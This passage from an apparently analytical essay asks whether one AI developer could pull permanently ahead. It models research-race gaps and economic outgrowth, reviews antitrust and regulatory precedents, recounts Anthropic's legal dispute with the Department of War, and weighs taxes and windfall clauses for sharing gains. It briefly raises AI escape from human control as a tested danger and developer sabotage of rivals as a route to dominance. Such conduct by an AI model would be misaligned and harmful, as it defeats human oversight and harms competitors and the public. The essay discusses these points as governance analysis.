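If the rival then speeds up by the same factor, the gap stops growing, and the rival is still only four months behind in calendar time. The leader would have to use its advantage to make the lead permanent, for instance by sabotaging the rival or persuading a government to shut it down.

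The result changes if the speed-up is not constant. Suppose the leader's pace doubles every four months, and the rival follows the same path four months later. When the rival automates, it is 8 months of old-pace progress behind. The gap grows to 16 months after four more months, and to 32 after another four. If research instead becomes so hard that both return to the old pace, the gap shrinks back to four months. Leaks would also narrow it. A rival with too few chips to speed up as much as the leader would keep falling further behind.

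### How much could AI speed up AI research?

The most direct measure comes from Anthropic, which reported in September 2026 that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of it Claude led. The company also reported no sustained doubling in the pace of its progress.

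These findings are compatible. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and people did the other 74% at their old speed, each project would take 74% as long as before, a speed-up of only 1.35 times. AI would have to eliminate half the time to double the pace, and 90% of it for a tenfold speed-up.

The calculation treats Anthropic's 26% as a share of working time, which it may not be, and leaves out any help Claude gives with the rest. It still shows why automation might have little effect for a long time and then suddenly a large one. Going from no automation to 50% doubles the pace, and so does going from 80% to 90%. The lack of a doubling so far is therefore only weak evidence that a large speed-up will never come.

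Progress across the industry looks steady too. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began rising 90% faster in April 2024, around the time developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. The best scores show no comparable acceleration since then. They rose at a rate of 14.7 points a year between August and December 2025 and 15.0 points a year from then until June 2026.

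*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that we should expect research to speed up greatly. The world's total research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the total cognitive work that AI can do is growing more than 500 times as fast. Once AI did as much research as people, total research effort would therefore start to grow at close to AI's rate.

Chips could hold this back. According to the same paper, developers use about 4.5 times as much computing power each year to train their biggest models. Better algorithms make that computing power go three times as far, and improvements added after the main training add roughly another factor of three. AI researchers could speed up software work, but they would still have to wait for chip factories, data centres and power stations.

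Software accounts for about 60% of progress, measured on a logarithmic scale because the gains multiply. If software research went ten times as fast and computing power grew at its usual rate, overall progress would be about 6.3 times as fast, and the rival in Illustration 1 would face a gap of 25 months instead of 40. If software research went only twice as fast, overall progress would be 1.6 times as fast and the gap would be just over six months. Even these figures may be too high, because AI researchers need computing power for their experiments.

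### Illustration 2: outgrowing the rest of the world

A developer might also win by becoming richer than everyone else combined. Suppose that a company or country produces 1% of world output and grows by 30% or 100% a year, while everyone else grows by 3%. At the start, the rest of the world produces 99 times as much as this actor. For the actor to hold 99% of world output, it must produce 99 times as much as the rest of the world, so the ratio between them has to change by a factor of 99 × 99, or 9,801. If g is the actor's growth rate, the number of years this takes is

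t = ln(9,801) / ln((1 + g) / 1.03)

| Actor's growth | Everyone else's growth | Share after 10 years | Years to reach 50% | Years to reach 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3% | 9% | 20 | 39 |
| 100% | 3% | 89% | 7 | 14 |
| 30% | 20% | 2% | 57 | 115 |

In the last row everyone else copies enough of the technology to grow by 20% a year, with 1.20 replacing 1.03 in the formula. The actor still pulls ahead, but it takes more than a century to reach 99%. The calculation assumes that:

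- the actor keeps up its growth rate for decades, without running short of energy, land or raw materials;
- the others do not learn its methods, buy its machines or grow faster by trading with it;
- nobody stops it by taxing it, breaking it up, cutting off its supplies or going to war;
- the things it produces do not become so cheap that their share of the value of world output stops rising.

Growth of 30% a year would be about ten times as fast as is usual in today's richest economies. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) reviews the case for growth that fast. The main argument is that companies could build more AI workers as they build more machines, whereas nobody can quickly increase the number of people. The paper also considers obstacles, including regulation, tasks that remain hard to automate, and customers who prefer things made by people. Korinek and Vipra cite a far more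 pessimistic estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu, that generative AI will add only 0.07 percentage points to annual growth over the coming decade. If the actor grew by 3.07% a year while others grew by 3%, it would need more than 13,000 years to reach 99%.

Starting at 1% is also generous for a company. World output is about $100 trillion a year, so 1% would be $1 trillion, more than ten times OpenAI's reported revenue. Starting from about $70 billion instead would add 11 years at 30% growth and four at 100%.

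At 30%, the rest of the world would have decades to respond, though the actor could use its growing wealth to influence that response long before it held half of world output. At 100%, there might be time for only one or two elections before it became too rich to challenge. Both cases hold only if others cannot copy what the leader does, and so far in AI they have been able to. A company or country would therefore probably have to win the research race before it could outgrow the world.

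### What would settle it

A lasting rise in the pace of progress would be the clearest sign that automated research was taking off. If the pace doubled, record scores on Epoch's index would rise by 30 points a year instead of 15, and the faster pace would have to continue through several new models to rule out one lucky breakthrough. OpenAI's perplexity figures are another measure, but Mowshowitz reports that they cover its base models, which have finished their main training but not the later stages that make them more useful. The figures would therefore miss much of the progress that developers now make in those stages.

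Judging whether one developer was pulling ahead would require tracking how many months the second-best developer trailed the leader over several generations of models. A faster pace alone would not be enough evidence, because all the leading developers might speed up together. If the pace doubled and the delay stayed at four months, the rival would still be competing, though with a larger gap in capability to close. A delay that grew to six months and then a year would be much stronger evidence of a runaway lead.

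Developers could also measure the speed-up directly by giving similar research projects to teams with and without their newest model and comparing how long each took. Repeating the test with each new model would show whether the speed-up was growing and how much waiting for people or chips still slowed research.

Public rankings mostly cover models that companies have released. A leading developer could keep its best models private and release only ones about as good as its competitors', so the race would look close while the real gap grew. Only someone with access to the unreleased models could tell, and a developer hoping to win would have good reason to deny outsiders that access.

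## Could law and government restrain a dominant AI company?

Outsiders can inspect a developer's unreleased models only if the developer agrees or the law requires it. Governments have brought very powerful companies under control before, but it usually took decades, and it worked because the companies still needed something the state could withhold.

### A company with its own army

Amodei cites the East India Company as a company that behaved partly like a state. It began in 1600 as a group of London merchants with a royal charter. In 1765 it gained the right to collect taxes in Bengal, and by 1803 it had an army of about 200,000 men.

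Parliament got its chance to intervene in 1772, when the company ran short of money and asked for a loan. Ministers lent it £1.4 million, and Parliament passed the Regulating Act of 1773. The directors then had to show ministers their letters from India about revenue, war and politics, and the Crown appointed judges to a new court in Calcutta. From 1784 a Board of Control, which included ministers, could rewrite the company's orders to its officials. Parliament ended the company's monopoly of trade with India in 1813 and closed its remaining commercial business in 1833. The Crown took over the government of India in 1858, after the Indian rebellion and 85 years after the Regulating Act.

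Parliament had several advantages over the East India Company. The company's charter expired unless Parliament renewed it, usually every 20 years, and its directors lived in London, where British courts could reach them. But many members of Parliament owned shares in the company, and a letter to India took about half a year. Because of this delay, Lord Wellesley, who became governor-general in 1798, conquered large territories before London replaced him in 1805. Ministers might also react too late to a developer whose AI systems did months of work in a day.

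This precedent offers little reassurance to people outside the restraining country. Restraining the company meant giving its power to a state that most of its subjects could not remove. Indians had no vote in Parliament, the conquests continued under the Board of Control, and British rule lasted 89 years after the company's rule ended.

A dominant AI company would also need things from its government, such as electricity, permission to build data centres, and courts to enforce its contracts. It would not need a charter that expired, but a legislature could create a similar requirement by licensing frontier training for a few years at a time. The company would then have to justify a renewal, whereas today the government has to justify intervening.

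### Breaking up Standard Oil and opening Bell's patents

Standard Oil once refined about 90% of American oil. In 1892 an Ohio court ordered its Ohio branch to leave the Standard Oil trust, but the owners reorganised under New Jersey's friendlier laws. The federal government sued in 1906, and in 1911 the Supreme Court upheld an order to split the company into 34 parts. By then, competitors had cut its share of refining to about two-thirds. Shareholders received shares in all the new companies, so John D. Rockefeller and his partners still owned them and grew richer.

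In one respect, a court could divide an AI company more easily than an oil company, because it could give every successor a full copy of the best model, which it could not do with a refinery. It would still have to divide the chips and the researchers. If the owners kept shares in all the successors, as Rockefeller did after the breakup of Standard Oil, they might have little reason to let those companies compete.

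The government tried a different remedy on the Bell System, AT&T's telephone monopoly. In 1949 it sued to separate AT&T from Western Electric, which made its equipment. The Defense Department wanted Bell kept whole because Bell did military work, and the government settled with AT&T in 1956. Bell kept Western Electric but had to stay out of most other industries and license its roughly 7,800 existing patents to American companies without charge.

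The economists Martin Watzinger, Thomas Fackler, Markus Nagler and Monika Schnitzer measured the effect in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (2020). They counted how often other companies' later patents cited Bell's, and compared this with citations of similar patents that the settlement did not affect. In a 2017 working version, they estimated that citations by other companies rose by about 17% in the first five years. Young and small companies accounted for most of the increase. But innovation did not increase in telephone equipment, where Bell still controlled the market and could shut competitors out.

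An order to share a dominant developer's technology might work the same way. Other industries could build new products with it, while competing developers still lacked the chips to challenge the leader. Such an order would also require more than the 1956 settlement did. Bell's patents were already public, but an AI company would have to hand over its secret methods and model weights, and a court would need experts to check that it had handed over everything.

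In 1974 the government sued AT&T again. The company agreed to a break-up in 1982 and carried it out in 1984. The military supported Bell in the 1950s, and it could support a dominant AI company in the same way, because a government that depends on a company for its defence has a reason not to weaken it.

### How long the Google search case has taken

The case against Google's search monopoly is the best recent guide to how fast American courts move. Judge Amit Mehta found that Google had illegally kept its monopoly, largely by paying companies such as Apple to make it their default search engine. *Search Remedies in Google Antitrust Case Can Work* (Sharma, 2026) describes the remedies, which limit Google's default contracts to one year and require it to give qualified competitors some of its search data. These competitors may also buy Google's search results, but in the first year for no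 more than 40% of their users' queries.

Both sides have appealed. Google wants the whole ruling overturned. The Justice Department and most of the states that sued wanted stronger measures that Mehta had refused, such as the sale of the Chrome browser, according to Verdict's *US government appeals remedy in Google search antitrust case*. In July 2026 they asked the appeals court to stop Google from sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others (MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026)). Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reports that the two sides jointly requested a hearing as early as 9 December 2026.

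Task length is a useful measure for comparing this pace with AI's. It is the time a skilled person would need for a task that an AI model has a 50% chance of completing. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) found that task length had doubled about every 196 days since 2019. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) puts the recent doubling time at roughly four months.

| Stage of the case | Date | Months since filing | Doublings at 196 days | Doublings at four months |
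|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government sues | 20 October 2020 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Judge finds Google liable | 5 August 2024 | 45 | 7 | 11 |
| Judge decides on remedies | 2 September 2025 | 58 | 9 | 15 |
| Remedies take effect | 3 February 2026 | 63 | 10 | 16 |
| Earliest appeal hearing requested | 9 December 2026 | 74 | 11 | 18 |

At the slower rate, which fits most of the years the case covers, task length grew about 500-fold between the filing and the decision on remedies. At four months per doubling, it would grow about 25,000-fold during a new case of the same length. If models could do an hour's work when the government sued, they could do 12 years' work by the time a judge chose a remedy. Nobody knows whether the trend will last that long, and METR already considers its measurements unreliable above 16 hours.

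The case also shows that a market can change during a lawsuit. ChatGPT did not exist when the government sued. Google now argues that AI companies should get none of its search data, partly because their products did not exist during the period the case covered (MacRumors, *Google Appeals Antitrust Ruling*, 2026). As of May 2026, Google did not yet have to share any data, because a technical committee had not settled the licence terms and privacy safeguards. By then, Apple had signed a multi-year deal to use Google's Gemini models in Siri. Sharma thinks the data sharing could still help competitors if the committee sets fair prices and keeps the data up to date.

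American law also allows a company to have a monopoly, as long as it didn't gain or keep it by unfairly excluding competitors. Google says it won "fair and square". An AI developer that got ahead through its own research could make the same defence, perhaps with better evidence. Even when the government wins, judges are reluctant to break up companies. In a separate case over Google's advertising technology, another judge ordered Google to open up its systems but rejected a break-up, according to Law360's *DOJ Touts 'Substantial' Ad Tech Fix, Leaves Room For Appeal*.

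### What governments can do in December 2026

The European Union has the broadest powers written specifically for AI. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, have experts test a model, and ask a developer to restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $70 billion in revenue, 3% would be $2.1 billion, or about 11 days' sales. European competition law allows fines of up to 10% of turnover and, in serious cases, a break-up.

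The EU's AI Act exempts research and development before a model goes on the market, and systems used only for military or national security purposes. A dominant developer could keep its best model outside the Act by using it only for research. A winning state project could claim the military and national security exemption. Withdrawing a model from Europe would leave it running everywhere else, and Europeans would lose access to a technology that their competitors still had.

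The American government can act faster, but mostly with powers that Congress wrote for other purposes. The Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that Congress must periodically renew, lets the president make companies accept and prioritise contracts for national defence. President Biden also used it in 2023 to make developers report large training runs, but President Trump later revoked that order. The act is better suited to increasing the supply of a product than to stopping its production. Export controls can cut off foreign users, as happened to Anthropic's in June 2026. Neither power lets the president take over a company on his own authority. In 1952, during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills without authority from Congress.

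The government can also choose what it buys. Losing federal contracts hurts a supplier that has many competitors, but a government that depended on a dominant developer would hurt itself by refusing to use that developer's products.

American states mostly require disclosure. California's SB 53 makes the largest developers publish their safety policies and report serious incidents, usually within 15 days. They must also send state officials regular summaries of the catastrophic risks they have found in using models internally, which makes SB 53 one of the few laws that cover more than released products. But the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which a company with $70 billion in annual revenue takes in every eight minutes or less. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026), and will require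 incident reports within 72 hours. Amodei describes both as transparency laws, and neither lets a state block a model. The Massachusetts proposal would go further by requiring independent tests every six months.

An official confirmed to Reuters that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, is investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers (*FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI*, 2026). The agency can compel companies to hand over documents and answer questions under oath. It could seek a court order to stop a company from misleading the public about safety, but it could not shut down a model merely because the model was dangerous.

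In September 2026 Trump and six technology companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a White House accord that calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

### Testing AI models like aircraft

Amodei's June 2026 proposal would fill the biggest gap in American law. He compares frontier models to aircraft, which need official certification before an airline can carry passengers on them. An independent tester would examine every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power for four dangers:

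- cyberattacks;
- help with biological weapons;
- escape from human control;
- automated research that could make the other dangers worse.

If the tests found an unacceptable risk, the government could block the model's release, or have the model withdrawn if it was already in use. A public agency could do the testing, or the government could authorise and inspect private testers. Developers would also have to report safety incidents promptly, protect their model weights from theft and hire people to try to break in.

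American aviation regulators had too little expertise of their own, so they let Boeing's employees do much of the work of certifying its 737 MAX. Two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The regulators then grounded the aircraft for 20 months, which shows that a government can withdraw a major company's product. But regulators would probably have even less expertise in AI, particularly if one developer employed most of the people who understood its methods.

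The rules could miss the real danger. Amodei writes that Anthropic has had this problem with its own safety policies, where fixed lists of requirements can put 95% of the work into things that turn out to matter little. He therefore wants rules that officials can tighten as new dangers appear. Frazier recommends that AI laws expire after a set period unless legislators renew them. That would help remove bad rules, but a dominant developer could use its influence to block the renewal of good ones.

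Power over a model's release does not extend to its private use, though the test for automated research does check for one way a private model could put its owner far ahead. A developer could also pass all four tests and still use a safe, obedient model to dominate markets or politics.

A government that can block a model could also use that power to reward its friends. Amodei would limit the power to the four dangers and add protections against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. How well those protections would work depends partly on whether courts can restrain a government that wants to punish a developer. Anthropic was already testing this when he wrote his proposal.

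### Anthropic and the Department of War

*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the fullest official account of the dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, and in July 2025 the department agreed to pay the company up to $200 million over two years. Anthropic allowed its models to analyse foreign intelligence and help with offensive cyber operations, but its terms prohibited their use for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare.

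That autumn the department asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous weapons and that existing surveillance law did not account for what AI could do. Amodei offered to help the department move to another supplier.

On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the department's terms. He threatened to designate the company a supply-chain risk if it refused, or perhaps to use the Defense Production Act to make it provide its services without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Anthropic is a danger to national security and the second implies that it is essential.

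Anthropic refused. On the afternoon of the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology and threatened civil and criminal consequences if the company did not help during the six-month transition. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. On 3 March he issued formal designations under two laws. The next day Emil Michael, the under secretary who had written the risk assessment, emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to agreeing on a contract.

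The government's central argument was about who should control the armed forces. Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking a veto over military operations and said elected leaders, not technology executives, should make those decisions. Michael argued the department could not rely on a model whose maker might build in hidden limits. He also claimed Anthropic had suggested that officials call it in real time for exceptions to its restrictions. These concerns would be more serious if Anthropic were dominant, because a company that supplied the only good military AI could decide which wars a democracy was able to fight.

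Anthropic accepted that the department could choose its suppliers, but its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) argues that Hegseth misused a law against sabotage to punish the company for its public statements and negotiating position.

Anthropic challenged the two designations in separate courts because each rested on a different law. In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government's main actions on 26 March, 27 days after Trump's announcement. Courts can evidently move far faster than they did with Google when asked to keep things as they are while a case continues.

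On 27 August Lin ruled mostly for Anthropic. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against it for its speech and had denied it a fair chance to respond. The law at issue in her court covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a system, and she found that Anthropic did not fit that definition. She also found no legal authority for barring contractors from other business with Anthropic. The evidence showed that Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down a model once the department had installed it.

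Lin rejected some of Anthropic's arguments, including its claim that Trump had clearly exceeded his constitutional powers, and ruled for several agencies that had taken no final action against the company. Government lawyers had already retreated from Hegseth's announcement, telling the court that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Department of War, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.

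The department argued that Lin's ruling did not affect its other designation, according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026). The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, was hearing the challenge to that designation, which it had refused to suspend in April. The court had weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against having judges manage how the military acquired AI during a war (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). At the May hearing, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" (Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*).

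On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. The law covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. Judge Gregory Katsas held that Anthropic manipulated Claude by training it to refuse some tasks, and that its motive did not matter (National Law Review, *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*). He thought the department could reasonably fear that a defence system using Claude would "fail to engage" (MeriTalk, *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*). He also ruled that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on AI policy.

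Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She wrote that a contractor would now have to accept the secretary's demands or risk being labelled a threat to national security, and she doubted that Congress meant a law against sabotage to cover an American company that openly built safety limits into its products. Katsas's reading is very broad, because every developer trains its models to refuse some requests. Another secretary could use that reading against a company with different limits.

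On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision would expose American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Seventeen former national security officials from both parties' administrations supported the request, noting that Hegseth had announced his decision four days before issuing the formal determination (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). On 18 November, the government urged the court to refuse, saying the case raised no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, with the request still undecided, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s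 Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to a rehearing, because it had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

### Who coerced whom?

The government could hurt Anthropic but did not make it drop its two restrictions. Anthropic told the California court that restoring all the measures could cost it several billion dollars in 2026 revenue. Anthropic was already big enough to risk that loss. A smaller company, or one that sold mostly to the government, might have given in.

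The department could cut off Anthropic because OpenAI was ready to replace it. But the government did not want to lose Mythos, Anthropic's best model, entirely. Senior White House officials discussed Mythos with Amodei in April, and news reports cited by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California indicated that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun deploying it. If Anthropic had been dominant, the government would have been more likely to try to compel it to work for the military. Because Hegseth never carried out his threat to use the Defense Production Act, no court has decided whether the act allows the government to demand a model without its maker's safety limits.

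Judges stopped the government from shutting Anthropic out of most federal work and from making military contractors choose between Anthropic and the Pentagon. But they have so far let the military exclude Anthropic from defence systems, which leaves the government with the most freedom where misuse of AI could be most dangerous.

The dispute also did not settle who should set limits on military AI. Stead and Hobbs call the dispute "a warning shot" about AI and concentrated power. Anthropic's restrictions were meant to prevent some abuses of such power, but voters did not choose them, and OpenAI or another supplier could offer different ones. If Congress wrote the limits into law, they would bind the military whichever company won. Amodei proposes several such laws, including a ban on using fully autonomous weapons against Americans. He would also give anyone facing government legal action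 access to AI at least as capable as the government's own, which would make it easier to challenge a state that had the best model.

### How the existing powers score

The table applies three of the four readiness tests to the main powers. The remaining test, sharing in the gains, depends mostly on taxes and ownership.

| Power | See what the developer does | Stop it | Correct or replace it |
|---|---|---|---|
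| EU AI Act | Partly: strong for models on the market, weak for research | Partly: can restrict a model in Europe | No |
| Competition law | Partly: can demand documents in an investigation | Slowly, unless a court grants a temporary order | Yes, if the company broke the law; often takes years |
| Defense Production Act | Partly: can require information | Poorly: suited to making companies produce | No |
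| Export controls | Little | Foreign use only | No |
| Government purchasing | Partly: can make inspection a contract term | Only the government's own use | Financial pressure only |
| State laws in force | Partly: includes some risks from internal use | No | No |
| FTC inquiry | Partly: can compel documents and testimony | Only with a court order or settlement | Only if it proves a violation |
| White House accord | Only if companies cooperate | No | No |
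| Amodei's June proposal (not law) | Yes, for the four dangers | Yes, for releases | No |

Governments are best at monitoring AI developers, but California's summaries depend on what developers choose to assess, and Europe's strongest inspection powers start when a model goes on sale. Giving inspectors access to models during training would remove much of this weakness. They could then tell a court or legislature that a developer was pulling ahead while it still had competitors.

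Stopping a developer is harder because no American law clearly lets officials shut down a dangerous model that the company uses only in its own data centres. An official could ask a judge for an emergency order, and a judge may act within weeks, as one did in the Anthropic case. But the official would need to show that the company was breaking a law, and using a very capable model for research is not illegal. Even with a suitable law, weeks might be too long if the developer's systems were improving themselves quickly.

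Correction is the weakest of the three. Competition law can divide a company that has broken the law, but no public body can remove a dominant developer's leaders just for using its lead badly. California's attorney general has some influence over OpenAI through its charitable foundation, under an agreement that covers no other developer. A legislature could let a court appoint new directors if a dominant developer seriously or repeatedly broke its safety duties, much as regulators can replace the management of a failing bank. The court would have to choose people independent of both the company and the president, because otherwise the power would stay with the company or pass to the president.

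## Could the wealth of a single winner be shared?

Replacing a dominant developer's directors would not give anyone else a share of its profits. Governments usually get a share by taxing companies, and a single winner would be easy to identify. But governments collect most of their revenue from wages. If wages fell and a government came to depend on one company for revenue, it would be in a weak position to demand more.

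### Why ordinary taxes would strain

Taxes on individuals' incomes and payrolls brought in more than four-fifths of American federal revenue in 2025, while the tax on company profits brought in about a tenth. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public finance in the age of AI*, work out what would happen as machines took over more of the work. Let L be labour's share of the economy's income, and let ε measure how much people cut back their work when their take-home pay falls. The most that a tax on wages can raise, as a share of output, is

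L / (1 + ε × L)

If ε is 0.5 and L is 65%, a wage tax could raise at most 49% of output. If L fell to 30%, the maximum would be 26%, roughly what American governments now raise from all taxes combined. To reach it, they would have to take 87% of wages. If L fell to 5%, a wage tax could raise only about 5% of output.

Profits are easier to move abroad than workers. A company can have a subsidiary in a low-tax country own its software and charge the rest of the group to use it, and an AI developer could do the same with its models. More than 130 countries agreed in 2021 to a minimum tax of 15% on large multinationals' profits. In January 2026 they exempted groups with American parent companies from the main cross-border rules, although each country can still apply the minimum to profits that companies book there.

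Automation could also make factories easier to move, because they would no longer need skilled workers nearby. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel imagine an investor with equal holdings in two countries. One country raises its tax, so the investor puts all new money into the other. The low-tax country ends up with twice as much of the investor's capital as the high-tax country after about a decade if investments return 5% a year, or after one year if they return 100%.

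Ireland shows how dependence on a few taxpayers can weaken a government. Ten companies pay more than half of its corporation tax. In 2016 the European Commission ordered it to collect €13 billion in unpaid tax from Apple, and the Irish government went to court alongside Apple to avoid collecting it. It lost in 2024. Ireland feared for its reputation with other multinationals, but a country that relied on one dominant developer for tax revenue would have no other large taxpayers to fall back on.

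Governments have rebuilt their tax systems before. Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, lists the modern income tax and value-added tax among the responses to earlier shifts in the economy, and notes that some of these responses came late.

### Profits, computers or spending?

Trammell and Patel want to tax capital. They revive the French economist Thomas Piketty's argument that wealth tends to concentrate in fewer and fewer hands, because the rich save more and earn higher returns. They think he was wrong about the past. A third hammer adds little when a worker has only two hands, so as owners accumulated more capital, their returns fell and wages rose. But if robots could do the workers' jobs equally well, returns would not fall in this way, and nearly all income would go to the owners.

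Those owners are a small group. Trammell and Patel put the Gini coefficient for American incomes at 0.42, for wealth at 0.75 and for publicly traded shares at over 0.9. In 2022, 42% of Americans owned no shares at all. Ownership of private companies is even more concentrated, and many AI developers have become very valuable before going public. Trammell and Patel conclude that a global, steeply progressive tax on capital would be essentially the only way to prevent extreme inequality.

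Albrecht (2026) replies in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* that such a tax would hurt workers for as long as people still had jobs. Suppose savers will not invest for less than 4% a year after tax. If the government takes half of the return, a project has to return 8% before tax, so nobody builds the ones that would return 5% or 6%. Workers then have fewer machines to work with, produce less and earn less. A worldwide tax would stop investors from moving their money to another country, but they could still spend it instead of investing it.

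Albrecht also doubts that labour's share would fall to zero. If AI equipment lost 30% of its value each year because newer models kept replacing it, and savers wanted a 3% return on top of that, capital would keep growing without limit only if equipment earned 33% a year, however much of it existed. He finds it more plausible that capital's share would level off at 60% or 70%. But the wage-tax formula shows that governments would be in trouble well before labour's share reached zero.

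His objection is weaker against a single winner, because much of its profit would come from having no competitors. Korinek and Lockwood distinguish the normal return, the minimum investors require, from rent, which is anything above that. If investors would have funded a developer for 10% a year and it earns 60%, the government can tax the other 50 points without changing their decision. In practice the two are hard to tell apart, because someone who backed ten developers, nine of which failed, needed the tenth to make up for the losses. A heavy tax announced early might therefore discourage some investment, but it would also shrink the prize for winning, which Naudé thought would make the race safer.

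Korinek and Lockwood would rely first on taxing consumption. A steady tax on spending takes the same share whether people spend now or later, so it does not penalise saving. Replacing all current American taxes would require a rate of about 37.5%. A tax on AI services sold to the public would work the same way, and governments could add it to existing sales taxes. A tax on the computers in data centres would discourage companies from building them, so Korinek and Lockwood would keep it mainly for a later stage, when AI systems or their owners reinvest nearly everything and consume so little that a tax on spending would miss most of the economy.

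At that stage, they compare taxing AI to harvesting a growing tree. In their simplest model, the best tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, so the tax would take about 4% of the AI's capital each year. Suppose the capital grows by 20% a year before tax. A 10% tax brings in two and a half times as much as a 4% tax in the first year, but the capital then grows by 8% a year instead of 15%. After about 14 years, the 4% tax brings in more each year. The best rate depends on how people value extra income, and another plausible assumption about this raises it to 11%.

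Korinek is an unpaid member of Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, though he and Lockwood wrote the paper without the company's input. Their model assumes that the government can collect any tax it sets, but a dominant developer might be able to prevent that.

### The windfall clause, worked through

Under a windfall clause, a company would agree, before it had won, to give away some of its profits if it did. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposes a version that covers profits too large to earn without a transformative breakthrough. The amount depends on the company's profits as a share of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. As with income tax, each rate applies only to the profits within its bracket.

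The IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) puts world output this year at about $126.3 trillion. A company whose profits equalled 5% of that would make $6.3 trillion. Under the illustrative rates that O'Keefe and colleagues published, it would owe:

| Slice of profits (share of gross world product) | Rate | Profit in the slice | Amount owed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 0.1% | 0% | $126 billion | $0 |
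| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $1,137 billion | $11 billion |
| 1% to 5% | 20% | $5,052 billion | $1,010 billion |
| **Total** | | **$6,315 billion** | **$1,022 billion** |

The rate would rise to 50% on profits above 10% of world output, but this company's profits do not reach that level. The company would give away 0.809% of world output, or about 16% of its profits. Divided among 8.3 billion people, that is $123 each per year. If the money went only to the poorest tenth of humanity, each person would get about $1,230, which would change many lives. Even the company's entire profit would come to only about $760 per person worldwide.

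In *Dos Capital*, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that a very small tax in a fully automated economy would let everyone live in great comfort, if somebody could enforce it. By the sums above, that would require an economy many times larger than today's. If world output grew tenfold and the company still earned 5% of it, each person would receive $1,230 under the clause, before allowing for population growth.

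O'Keefe and colleagues thought companies might sign because the promise would cost them little in advance. A company with a 1% chance of such profits gives up very little by promising part of them. American courts generally judge a company's donations by what its managers could reasonably expect at the time, so shareholders would struggle to challenge the promise later. O'Keefe and colleagues compare the promise to the share options Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, when investors had recently valued the company at $100 million. The options later earned him more than $5 billion.

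By the same reasoning, signing becomes more expensive as a company gets closer to winning. The combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic is already close to the lowest threshold, $126 billion in profit, though neither company is near the 1% bracket, where the clause starts to matter. A company that signed alone would also worry that investors would prefer a competitor that hadn't signed. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that a company might use loopholes or break its promise. They think taxation might be better overall, but a clause needs only the company's consent, and it can send money to people in other countries.

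### What Alaska and Norway did with their oil money

Alaska and Norway have turned a sudden source of wealth into a lasting public asset. In 1976 Alaska's voters amended the state constitution to put at least a quarter of its mineral royalties into a permanent fund. The legislature can spend the fund's earnings but not its capital. Since 1982 the state has paid almost every resident, including children, an equal dividend each year. The dividend has ranged from $331 in 1984 to $3,284 in 2022, and was $1,000 in 2025.

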